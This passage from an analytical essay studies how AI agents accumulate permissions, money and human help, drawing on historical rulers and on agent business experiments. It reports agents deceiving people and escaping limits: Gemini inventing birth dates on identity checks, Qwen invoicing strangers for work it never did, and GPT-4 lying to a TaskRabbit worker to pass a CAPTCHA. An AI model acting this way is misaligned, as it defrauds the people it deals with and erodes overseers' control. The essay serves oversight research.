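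These are constructed cases, and nobody has measured how often deployed agents widen their authority this way. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on blocking a bad change but very little on undoing its effects on everything the agent later built on it.

### Expiring access and what it costs

The usual remedy for privilege creep is to withdraw permissions automatically. A company can give each one an end date, issue access for one task and cancel it when the task ends, or have somebody review the whole list every few months.

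The grant-and-withdrawal model shows what an end date can do. Suppose each permission expires after three months unless somebody renews it, and people renew a share *q* of those that come up. A permission then lasts 3/(1 − *q*) months on average, and the stock settles at

3*g* / (1 − *q*)

With two grants a month, the result depends almost entirely on how people handle renewals:

| Rule | Permissions after five years | Settles at |
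|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals | 120 | Never |
| 5% withdrawn each month, no expiry | 38 | 40 |
| Three-month expiry, 97% renewed | 91 | 200 |
| Three-month expiry, half renewed | 12 | 12 |
| Three-month expiry, none renewed | 6 | 6 |

Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests. If managers renewed permissions at that rate, an agent whose permissions expired every quarter would have more than twice as many after five years as an agent whose permissions had no expiry dates but were withdrawn at 5% a month.

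Expiring access also interrupts useful work. An agent that writes a quarterly report may have lost its access by the day the report is due, and after this happens twice, a company will be tempted to issue a key that never expires. Arrakis found such keys in 19% of the agents it examined.

Granting access for a single task leaves no unused permissions behind, but someone or something has to decide what each task needs. People who make this decision many times a day stop reading the requests. Software doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. But software makes other mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. It usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed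 to it. For example, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one, which is privilege creep on a small scale.

Reviews take a lot of work because companies often don't know who has access to what. In the Syskit survey, 83% of managers said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4% could have produced a full report within an hour, and 55% would have needed a day or more. Companies that need that long are unlikely to review their permissions every month.

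Giving people better choices may help more than asking them to choose more often. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* granted limited permissions, such as access to one folder, 3.5 times as often when the system suggested them. Claude Code's automatic mode goes further and suspends a user's broadest rules while it is on, without asking anyone to delete them. But rules that people write in advance can be too loose. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action did.

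### Whether growing permission is earned trust

Agents may be getting more freedom because they have earned it, just as companies give experienced employees higher signing limits. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Requiring fewer human approvals need not make agents less safe either. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks.

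This is a good reason to grant more permissions, but it doesn't explain why companies fail to revoke old ones. An agent that did excellent work on a payroll project may have earned a larger role in the next project, but not continued access to the payroll. An employee's reputation also stays with the same person, while a company may replace the model behind an agent overnight and leave its permissions unchanged.

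Approvals are weak evidence of trust. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Testers who had seen 50 harmless requests were much more likely to approve the dangerous one, although they had some reason to expect the next request to be harmless.

Zhang and Zhang accept that a good record can justify giving an agent more authority, but only up to a limit. They argue that competence does not show that an agent will resist a malicious instruction, and that the agent itself often produces the test results and logs that count in its favour. In their design, the user sets the limit at the start, and only a new grant from the user can raise it. Within that limit, the system can expand the agent's authority when the evidence is good and reduce it at any time. If the agent changes in a way the grant did not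 allow for, the system suspends the grant, even when the next action looks minor. The drawback is that a user who sets the limit too low will have to keep raising it, and may do so as carelessly as people approve commands.

### Records that could separate trust from neglect

Most of the available figures are snapshots. If 44% of agents have been idle for 180 days, the company may have neglected them for years, or it may have tried out many agents last winter and dropped them. To tell which, it would need to record every grant, use, renewal and withdrawal of a permission for each agent over several years, along with the task involved and the model the agent ran on at the time. These records would give actual values for *g* and *r* and show whether withdrawals keep pace as the stock of permissions grows.

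If agents gain permissions mostly by earning trust, new permissions should follow good performance, agents should use what they receive, and companies should cut access after serious mistakes or a change of model. If permissions pile up mostly through neglect, the share an agent doesn't use should rise with its age, and companies should withdraw permissions in bursts after an audit or an accident. Comparing agents' records with those of human staff at the same company would show whether the buildup is any worse for agents.

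A company with several hundred agents could also run an experiment in which it sets the permissions of a randomly chosen half to expire after three months and leaves the rest under its normal rules. After two years, it could compare how many permissions each group held and used, and count how often an expired permission had stopped legitimate work. The renewal rate would matter most, because if managers renewed nearly everything, the expiry dates would have added work and removed few permissions.

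## What history shows about rulers who built power from limited grants

In 27 BC the Roman senate put Augustus in command of several provinces for ten years. It renewed the command five times, extending it to fifty years in total, and he died with about ten years left. Other rulers and officials have turned limited grants into much greater power, while some limits on powerful offices held for centuries. Comparing the two kinds of case gives some idea of which limits matter.

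### Augustus and the powers of other men's offices

Augustus had already won Rome's civil wars when he offered to share the government of the provinces with the senate. According to Cassius Dio in *Roman History, 53.12*, the senate got the peaceful provinces, and Augustus kept those that faced enemies or might revolt, where the soldiers were. Augustus said he wanted to spare the senators the danger. Dio, writing more than two centuries later, thought he wanted to leave them unarmed. The senate's governors kept some troops at first, but far fewer than Augustus had.

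Four years later Augustus resigned as consul, one of the two heads of government whom Romans elected each year. In return, Cassius Dio writes, he received for life the powers of two other offices. A tribune could veto the acts of other officials but commanded no troops. A proconsul commanded troops in a province but had to give up his command when he crossed the sacred boundary of Rome. The senate exempted Augustus from this rule and placed him above the other governors. He could therefore veto the acts of officials in Rome while commanding most of the army.

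Near the end of his life, Augustus wrote an account of his achievements, which survives as the *Monumentum Ancyranum (Res Gestae Divi Augusti)*. In chapter 34, he says he surpassed everyone in influence but had no more official power than his colleagues in each office. Romans who checked one office at a time might have agreed, but none of those colleagues held all his other powers as well.

By the time the senate granted these powers, it could no longer take them back. Augustus had raised a private army at 19, and by 27 BC no rival army remained. Cassius Dio writes that Augustus also spent public money as he liked, although he officially kept it separate from his own. The grants made his rule look lawful, which probably helped it last, but his power did not come from them. They are better evidence that an assembly may keep approving requests long after it has lost the ability to refuse them.

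### The Medici and offices that lasted two months

The republic of Florence tried hard to stop any one family from taking over. It drew the names of its highest officials by lot from bags of approved candidates, and they served for only two months. A man could not serve if he had recently held the office or if a close relative was in office, according to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*.

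Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, dominated Florence's government from 1434 until he died in 1464. He held its top post for only three two-month terms in his life. He also spent a year on a board that managed the state's borrowing and served on a few commissions (Padgett and Ansell, 1993, *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*). His influence came mainly from marriages, business partnerships and loans. The Medici had ties to old families whom the ruling group had shut out and to newer families who wanted a patron. The two groups rarely dealt with each other, so each could believe that Cosimo was on its side.

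Cosimo's opponents tried to stop him in September 1433 by having him arrested and banished, but he had already moved much of his money out of the city. His supporters stayed eligible for office, and a year later the lottery happened to put too many of them in government for his opponents to control. His chief rival called up armed men, which turned neutral citizens against the ruling group. An assembly then approved a *balìa*, a temporary commission with emergency powers, which recalled Cosimo and exiled his rival. The two-month terms had helped Cosimo because they also limited how long his enemies could keep control.

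Under the Medici the lottery continued, but in many years officials called *accoppiatori* selected the candidates who could be drawn, as they had in a milder form under the previous rulers. A 2023 article, *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination*, attributes the family's long control of the city to emergency commissions and its grip on the electoral lists. Someone who looked only at who held office would have missed most of this. Even before Cosimo's return, the chronicler Giovanni Cavalcanti heard that Florence was governed more at dinners and in studies than in the palace. Witt (1976), *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407*, opens with that passage.

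Florentines could still take the power back. They expelled the Medici in 1494 and again in 1527, and foreign armies helped the family return both times. The republic lost the means to remove them after an imperial army besieged the city and forced it to surrender in 1530. Two years later a new constitution recognised a Medici duke and abolished the old offices. The Medici took almost a century after Cosimo's return to become formal monarchs, and they depended on outside troops for the last step.

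### The East India Company and its two grantors

In 1600, Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. Her successor removed the end date in 1609 but kept the right to withdraw the grant. For a century and a half the Company was mainly a trading business, though it had its own forts and soldiers.

In October 1764 the East India Company's army defeated the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and two of his allies at Buxar. The following August the emperor granted the Company the *diwani* of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, the right to collect their taxes on his behalf. In return, the Company owed him 2.6 million rupees a year, according to Bhattacharya (2024) in *Yesterdate*. But *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* points out that the emperor did not control any of the three provinces when he granted this right. Within a decade the Company stopped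 paying him, and he could not make it resume.

The grant was still very valuable to the Company. The University of Exeter's *1765, The Grant of Diwani* notes that the Company used the taxes to finance both its trade and its military operations. The soldiers it paid for then protected its ability to collect taxes. Augustus had gained his army before he received his grants, whereas the Company used its grant to pay for further expansion.

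The British government was in a much stronger position than the emperor because the Company's directors lived in London under British law and, in 1773, needed a government loan. Parliament used that need to start regulating the Company. It put a government board over the Company's political affairs in 1784, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and transferred its Indian territories to the Crown in 1858. Parliament succeeded in revoking the Company's power, but it took 85 years and a major rebellion in India. The people of Bengal, who had never granted the Company any power, did not regain theirs.

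### Robert Moses and the bondholders

Robert Moses ran much of New York's public building from the 1930s to the 1960s. He never won an election, and he lost the 1934 race for governor by 800,000 votes, according to Time's *Robert Moses*. Governors and mayors appointed him to separate posts in parks, roads, bridges and housing, and after the Second World War he held eleven titles at once.

Robert Moses's main source of independence was the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public corporation the state created in 1933. Such authorities were meant to be temporary. Robert Caro's 1974 articles on Moses, reposted as *the power brokeriii* (2021), explain that a typical authority built one bridge or tunnel, paid off its bonds from the tolls, handed the structure to the city and closed. Triborough had spare toll income and kept building, issuing new bonds that postponed its closure.

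The bonds also restricted the state. In the law published as the New York State Senate's *Agreement of the state*, New York promised not to reduce the authority's rights until its bondholders were repaid. It also agreed not to build competing crossings over certain stretches of water. Because the promise was a contract, a later legislature could not simply vote to cancel it.

A case from after Moses's time shows how strong such promises could be. In 1975, another authority he had once led raised a parkway toll from 10 to 25 cents. The legislature reversed the increase and required a review of at least 120 days before any future increase. In *Patterson v. Carey*, Judge Jasen (1977) ruled for New York's highest court that the law violated the bondholders' contract. By then the authority had repaid all but $8.3 million of a $40 million debt, but the remaining fifth was enough to protect its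 control over the toll. The court accepted that a serious public emergency could justify changing such a contract, but it did not consider traffic on local streets serious enough.

Mayor John Lindsay met the same obstacle when he tried to use Triborough's income to support the subway. Governor Nelson Rockefeller succeeded in 1968 by merging Triborough into a new transport agency. He needed the agreement of Chase Manhattan, which represented the bondholders and was run by his brother David. Professor Nerdster's *Chapter 49*, a summary of Caro's book, says that Rockefeller also won Moses over by promising him a role in the new agency. Moses ended up as a consultant. The mayor no longer had the means to take back Triborough's money, but the governor could do it once the bondholders agreed.

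How much power Moses had is disputed. Caro's biography presents him as beyond democratic control for decades. City Journal's *Robert Moses Reconsidered* replies that he mostly built what politicians, businesses and newspapers already wanted. A regional plan had proposed many of his roads in 1929, before he was prominent, and elected officials approved the projects and evictions. He is therefore a much weaker example of unlimited power than Augustus.

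City Journal's account of the Cross-Bronx Expressway shows how separate approvals can limit later choices. The city approved the road in sections, and workers had finished both ends by the time about 1,400 families in the middle organised against it. Elected officials could still formally refuse the last section, but refusing had become very expensive because the finished ends would have been wasted.

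### Dictators and doges

Early Rome regularly gave one man more power than Moses ever had, and got it back. In a crisis, usually on the senate's advice, a consul named a dictator to carry out a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator outranked every other official, but he could serve for at most six months, and Romans expected him to resign earlier if he finished the job. Cincinnatus, the most famous dictator, is said to have gone back to his farm after about two weeks. That story may be partly legend, but Romans appointed dictators dozens of times before 201 BC, and none of them became a permanent ruler.

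The office then fell out of use for over a century. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after capturing Rome with an army that looked to him for rewards, and this time it had no fixed end. He resigned, but Julius Caesar later took the title for one year, then for ten, and finally for life. The title had not changed. Early dictators led citizens who expected to return to their farms, while Sulla and Caesar led soldiers who depended on their general for land and money. The six-month limit had worked as long as no dictator had an army that would help him ignore it. (Augustus refused the title, which Caesar had made unpopular.)

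Venice's elected head of state, the doge, served for life. Early doges had wide powers, and some tried to pass the office to their sons. The leading families responded by making each new doge swear an oath. From the thirteenth century, whenever a doge died, a committee revised the oath for his successor, generally making it stricter. Another committee examined the dead doge's conduct and could make his heirs pay for abuses. Over time the oath barred doges from owning land abroad or opening letters from foreign governments without others present, and it restricted their relatives' careers.

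Councils of nobles also controlled the money and the fleet. When Doge Marino Faliero plotted to seize full power in 1355, one of these councils had him beheaded. A century later the same council forced Francesco Foscari to resign after 34 years in office. The system lasted until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. But it limited only the doge. A closed group of noble families shared the power he lost, which helps explain why they kept tightening his oath.

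### What separates the two groups

| Holder | Who could take the power back | Did one body see all the grants? | Separate income or force | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus | Nobody, after the civil wars | Yes, the senate | Both | Ten-year terms, always renewed |
| Medici | Citizens, until 1530 | No | Bank; later, foreign armies | Two-month offices |
| East India Company | Parliament, but not the emperor | No | Both | None on the tax grant |
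| Robert Moses | The state, if bondholders agreed | No | Tolls | When the bonds were repaid |
| Early dictators | Nobody, but the office soon ended | Yes, the senate | Neither | Six months |
| Doges | Councils of nobles | Yes, the councils | Little of either | None |

An end date limits a ruler's power if somebody can refuse to renew the grant and enforce that refusal. End dates alone do not explain which rulers stayed limited. Augustus's command had an end date and the doge's office did not, yet it was the doge whose power shrank.

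Oversight by a single body helped in Venice, where one committee could review the doge's whole position and close gaps. It would have made Robert Moses easier to judge, since he got some of his posts from the city and others from the state. But the Roman senate knew about all of Augustus's powers, because it had voted for them, and could do nothing about them.

The grantor's power to revoke separates the groups better, but this is partly circular, because a ruler whom nobody can remove has by definition escaped the limits. It is more useful to ask how grantors lost that power. In all four cases of growth, the holder had income or soldiers that the grantor did not control. The early dictators and the later doges had little of either. The history of the dictatorship supports this explanation best, because the same title became dangerous when its holders had armies loyal to them.

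### The ambitious people who failed

These six cases cannot show how often limited grants grow into great power. Historians write about Augustus and Cosimo because they succeeded, and far fewer people have heard of those who collected offices or money without gaining much power.

Suppose 1,000 officials each hold several limited posts, and 200 of them also have an independent income. Five become rulers, all from the 200. The risk that an official with an independent income becomes a ruler is therefore 2.5%, which is worth guarding against but far from certain. Somebody who studies only the five rulers may conclude that an independent income is extremely dangerous, because all five had one and the 195 others who had one are left out.

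Florence provides some of the missing cases of failure. Padgett and Ansell list four families with more than 150,000 florins of wealth in 1427, and only the Medici went on to rule. The Strozzi were about one and a half times as rich as the Medici. The Alberti had been the pope's main bankers before the Medici, and they ended up in exile. Independent wealth may have been necessary for the Medici's rise, but it wasn't enough. Padgett and Ansell also doubt that Cosimo de' Medici planned to take over the state. They think he discovered what his network could do only during a war in the 1420s, and that historians who credit him with a grand design are reading the outcome back into his early life.

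The bias can also run the other way, hiding cases where limits failed. People who gained influence quietly, through several minor posts and well-placed friends, may have left few records and so go uncounted as successes. Limits that failed early are also less famous than the doge's oath. A fair study would start with everyone who held a given kind of grant, such as all the heads of New York's public authorities, and follow them whether or not they became powerful.

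### How far AI agents resemble these rulers

Unlike Augustus and the Company, AI agents in 2026 have no army. They usually run on computers that belong to somebody else, and the operator can switch them off or cancel their accounts. In this respect most agents are closer to an early Roman dictator, whose term was limited to six months. They would be much more like Augustus if they controlled enough money, computing power or physical force to keep running after their operator told them to stop.

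Augustus and Moses were also individuals who pursued power for decades, and those around them knew they wanted it. An instance of a model may stop after an hour, and nobody knows whether agents have lasting ambitions. The coordinator on the OpenAI message board inherited notes and a role from an earlier agent, but the group lasted only days. The Company is a better parallel because it outlived all its founders. However, its shareholders always wanted a profit, which gave it a steady aim that a group of agents may lack.

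Checks on AI agents also need to work faster than checks on these rulers did. Sixty years passed between Cosimo's return to Florence and the first expulsion of his family, and Parliament had decades to regulate the Company. By contrast, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within five days of the board's first message. A yearly review, which might have been frequent enough for Venice, would be far too slow for such agents.

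Other parts of the comparison fit well without assuming anything about what agents want. A company that reviews each agent's permissions separately could miss a dangerous combination, just as someone checking Augustus's offices one at a time would have missed how unusual it was to combine them. Managers who could refuse to renew an agent's access but renew it without review repeat the senate's mistake. An agent that simply answers requests from every department could become as hard to do without as Cosimo, who also mostly responded to requests.

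Moses's bonds have a close equivalent in ordinary business. Suppose an insurer signs a five-year contract promising hospitals that its AI agents will settle every claim within an hour. A year later, its security staff want to withdraw the agents' access to the payment system. The insurer is still technically able to do this, but the hospitals could sue. The contract would help protect the agents' access, even though they did not write it and may not know about it. The insurer could avoid this problem by including a clause in the original contract that lets it suspend the service for safety reasons.

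The historical comparison is strongest for the people who control agents. A developer whose agents work for 10,000 firms has a limited grant from each, and no firm can see what the others have granted. The developer also has its own income and may have an ambitious founder. If it could direct all those agents toward its own ends, its position would be much closer to that of Moses or the Company than any single agent's is.

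## Whether money turns a narrow permission into a wide one

Most permissions give an agent access to one thing, such as a customer list. But permission to spend $100 gives an agent access to whatever somebody will sell for $100, and its operator can't list those things in advance because sellers keep offering new ones. Robert Moses kept building for decades partly because he had toll income to spend.

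Economists call money fungible because any dollar can replace any other and buy anything with a price. Giving an agent money therefore weakens limits on its tools. Suppose a company gives a research agent no tool for scraping (copying web pages in bulk) but lets it spend $100 a day on information services. According to *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, a post by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, one company sells scraping for a cent per query to anyone with a digital wallet. At that price, the agent could buy 10,000 queries a day. Other sellers offer browser sessions, image generation and contact details for sales prospects.

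Agents can also buy computing to run more agents. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in three days, or roughly $133 per agent per day. At that price, a thousand agents with $100 a day each could pay for another 750. If the cost of computing falls by 75% in a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same money would then pay for 3,000.

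### Why money helps with almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument, using the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. Such an AI would try to get money, factories and energy because each would let it make more paper clips. An AI whose goal was to cure a disease would have similar reasons to acquire resources.

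The argument works best for goals that have no natural end. A purchasing agent told to buy 500 chairs for at most $20,000 has little use for more money once the chairs arrive, though it might still find a reserve useful in case the supplier fails. But business goals are often open-ended. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, compares a future company with no staff to Bostrom's paper-clip maker, with shareholder value in place of paper clips.

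Most experiments with agents in business can't test whether agents seek money for their own purposes, because people told the agents to make money. The experiments do give some idea of how well agents can acquire resources when they try.

### How agents pay

An agent can pay with a virtual card, from a company's bank account or from a digital wallet, which holds the keys to digital money. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes four new standards for these payments. Google's AP2 lets a seller verify that a user authorised a purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy things inside a chat. The other two, MPP and x402, let software pay other software.

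An x402 payment takes four steps:

1. The agent requests something from a website, such as a page of data.
2. The website replies with a price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required".
3. The agent repeats its request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger.

No person has to approve the payment. Nearly all the money moves in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.

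Headline figures for x402 greatly exaggerate how much agents spend. Hodge's employer, the blockchain-analysis company TRM, counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions on three blockchains since May 2025. After TRM removed addresses that paid themselves and other suspicious patterns, about half the money remained, or $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looks like spending by agents. Hodge puts agents' spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which two to four agents could spend at $100 a day each.

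Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, reached a similar conclusion about Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. They found that 21% of payments there were fictitious, for example because a wallet paid itself, and another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Of the $44.1 million that changed hands, at most $20.3 million reached independent sellers, and they could trace only about $188,000 to a service they could name.

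These studies leave out agents that pay by card. Hodge's test would also miss an agent that pays one seller the same price every time, because an ordinary script does that too. But the data give little evidence that agents already have a large economy of their own.

### Four limits on spending

People use the phrase "spending limit" for several different rules:

| Limit on | Example | What it leaves open |
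|---|---|---|
| Each payment | No payment above $50 | Any number of payments |
| Each day | At most $100 a day | Any total over time, or over many agents |
| Holdings | Never more than $1,000 in the account | Any amount of spending, if money keeps coming in |
| What the agent may buy | Only from approved sellers | Any amount, and anything those sellers stock |

A daily limit of $100 lets one agent spend $36,500 a year and a thousand agents spend $36.5 million. A limit on holdings can allow even more. If the owner refills a $1,000 account every night, one agent can spend $365,000 a year. The agent can also convert cash into things the limit doesn't count, such as prepaid computing.

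Limits on single payments work poorly for agents because agents' payments are so small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days, worth $639,049, or about five and a half cents each. An agent could make 1,800 payments of that size in a day for about $100, and a bank that reviewed only payments above $10 would review none of them.

Only the fourth limit makes money less fungible. It works well if the approved seller offers one product, but much less well if the seller is a cloud provider or a large online marketplace. A company that wants to control both the amount and the use of an agent's money therefore needs at least two of these limits.

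Payment companies offer various combinations of controls. According to Cross's *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (2026), Walmart planned to let customers set spending limits for their agents and require approval before a purchase. The payments processor FIS has called for virtual cards with both a spending limit and a list of approved merchants. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has given users more control over how their agents trade. The internet company Cloudflare has announced wallets for agents, but InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) notes that their controls limit single payments, not sequences of them. Smaller projects often have weaker controls. When Jin and colleagues classified 377 problems that developers had reported in blockchain agent projects,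 missing security controls were the most common.

### How earnings escape the first budget

An owner might give an agent one fixed budget and never add to it. If the agent can keep what it earns, this doesn't fix how much it can spend. Suppose it gets back *q* dollars in sales for every dollar it spends, and then spends all of that too. When *q* is less than 1, a starting budget *B* pays for total spending of

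*B* + *qB* + *q*²*B* + … = *B* / (1 − *q*)

An agent with a budget of $1,000 can spend $2,000 in total if it recovers 50 cents of every dollar it spends, and $10,000 if it recovers 90 cents. If it breaks even, it can spend the same $1,000 again and again, so its total spending has no limit even though it never has more than $1,000 at one time.

If *q* is above 1, the budget grows. An agent that spends its whole budget each month and gets back $1.10 for every dollar would turn $1,000 into about $3,100 after one year and $31,000 after three. In practice *q* would probably fall as the business grew, since a shop in an office lunchroom soon runs out of new customers.

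A limit on everything the agent ever pays out would prevent this, because it would count a dollar again each time the agent earned it back and spent it. But it would also force a successful business to stop buying inventory.

### Agents that ran businesses

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test by Andon Labs, gives some real values for *q*. In late 2026, Andon Labs, which builds businesses for agents to run, had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a bank account, a debit card and the ability to start sub-agents. *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 lost money, $2,742 in total.

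The businesses made 12 sales worth about $826 and must have spent about $3,570, so they recovered about 23 cents of each dollar spent. At that rate, a business that started with $1,000 and spent its revenue too could spend about $1,300 in total. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and recovered 41 cents per dollar. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, because it spent only $65 per business on advertising.

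Leaving out the cost of running the models inflates these values of *q*. But the businesses had only 77 hours to recover what they spent on advertising, which may have lowered the values.

Bottleneck Labs got worse results when it gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time, and together they spent only about $360 of their $2,100. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. A spending limit would not have stopped the agent from sending them, because they were meant to bring money in. In an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent spent about $100 in a day trying to promote an app, which gained five users and no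 new revenue.

Agents have also managed larger sums. The owners of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff but also placed large, unnecessary orders. By September, the shop was empty and losing money fast, according to a news report relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

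Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona got permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also bought 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month Mona had spent more than three quarters of its budget and made $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went to setting up the café, so the early losses alone don't prove much. But Tuutti (2026) found in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

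The best documented success is the small office shop that Claude ran for Anthropic's staff, which Anthropic described as a test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources". The shop lost money at first, but *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and fixed procedures largely eliminated the weeks with losses. Even then, Claude nearly agreed to a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 law. Claude had no access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase. People also stocked the shelves, and the customers worked in the same building. The shop is therefore good evidence that an agent can price and sell goods at a profit, but weak evidence that it could expand without help.

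Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, and the best score has risen by about $822 a month as newer models have come out. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, but it provides a steady supply of customers, which the agents in the real tests mostly failed to find.

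### What money cannot easily buy

Many kinds of power can't be bought legally, including court rulings and seats in parliament. An agent might pay for advertising or other ways to influence the people who decide, or hire people to act for it. But either group can refuse, and even great wealth often doesn't bring power, as with the Strozzi, who were richer than the Medici but never ruled Florence.

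Banks and sellers also check who is paying. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab block unauthorised agents from moving their customers' money, and Schwab stops at least ten attempts a week, according to Cross. An agent can pass an identity check by lying. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to. Simple checks may therefore stop honest agents more often than dishonest ones.

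An agent that uses its owner's account does not need to lie. The bank knows who is responsible, and rules that add up linked accounts could treat a thousand agents as one customer. A digital wallet avoids the bank, since whoever has the key can spend the money. But few sellers accept these payments. Ling and colleagues traced more than 25,000 x402 offers on Base to only 811 recipients, and 249 of those had ever earned at least $10. The company that issues USDC can also freeze the tokens at an address.

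### Companies as legal owners

In most legal systems an AI agent cannot own property, so any money it controls belongs to a person or a company. This restriction may matter less than it seems. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents don't need their own money, because a business can let them draw on its funds under set conditions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the payments company Ant International already offers a business account that agents can use this way.

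People could also set up a company that owns the money and signs the contracts, and let an agent make all its decisions. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom Davis quotes, thinks this would make the company's rights "effectively rights of the algorithm", including the rights to own property and to spend money on political campaigns. In the United States, such a company could hide who controls it.

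This workaround needs a person to form the company, and it often depends on people afterwards. For example, a court can order a bank to freeze the company's account. LoPucki doubts that governments could regulate these companies, because American states compete to attract businesses and a company can easily move between states. Davis is more optimistic and suggests that the law could require companies to disclose their owners and directors, and could bar non-humans from either role.

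### Whether competition removes the profits

If one agent finds a profitable business, others can copy it and lower their prices until the profit disappears. Copies of one model may do this especially quickly, because they tend to have the same ideas. In a competitive version of *Vending-Bench 2*, agents with vending machines at the same location got into price wars.

Competition is a good reason to expect *q* to fall towards 1, but not necessarily below it. A business that breaks even can still pay for its stock and computing, so it can keep operating without growing. Agents might also avoid competing, as the sellers did in Anthropic's pricing game. Fraud is another way to make money without offering a better product, though Qwen's invoices produced no revenue.

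An agent doesn't need to make a profit if its owner keeps supplying money. The thousand agents with $100 a day could spend their $36.5 million a year without selling anything. For now, large sums are much more likely to come from budgets that people approve than from what agents earn.

### What would count as open-ended growth

The clearest evidence would be an agent that started with a fixed budget, received no more money or free help, and earned more than it spent for at least a year. Its costs would have to include computing and any work people did for it. Investigators would need its bank records, because owners can cheaply inflate a count of payments.

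They would also need to know how many other agents had started the same way, because in a large group a few will succeed by luck. Testing the successful ones again with new budgets would help separate skill from luck.

The agent's *q* would also have to stay above 1 as its budget grew from $1,000 to, say, $1 million, and after competitors copied its methods. If *q* fell below 1 once the agent had served its first customers, the growth would stop even if no one set a limit.

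What the agent bought would matter as well. An agent that spent its shop's profits on more stock would just be running a bigger shop. But if it began to buy computing for projects unrelated to the shop, it would have turned permission to run a shop into a much wider permission.

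## Whether agents can get people to act for them

An agent that lacks a permission may be able to find a person who has it. Suppose a company bars its sales agent from opening the customer list. That rule applies to the agent's account, so it doesn't stop a clerk from opening the list and emailing the agent a copy. The agent could offer the clerk $200, argue truthfully that sharing the list would help customers, or claim falsely that the manager had approved it. It could instead openly ask the manager for access.

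Each of these would need a different safeguard. A spending cap limits what an agent can pay, but it can argue or lie while spending almost nothing. Companies want agents to ask openly, because that leaves the decision with somebody entitled to make it. But asking may also be the easiest way for an agent to gain power, since it breaks no rule and works whenever the manager isn't paying attention. In Anthropic's coding study, for example, most testers let the dangerous command through.

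### From a gig worker to a software maintainer

The best-known case of an AI system deceiving someone into helping it dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was testing an early version of GPT-4. The model needed help with a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it contacted a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. According to Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the model said it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

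The testers had arranged most of this. They instructed the model to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit login, so although the model made up the lie, it didn't choose to involve a person. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay, adds that the testers supplied a debit card with $250 on it. The testers later noted in *ARC Evals new report* that the exchange came from an earlier version of their method.

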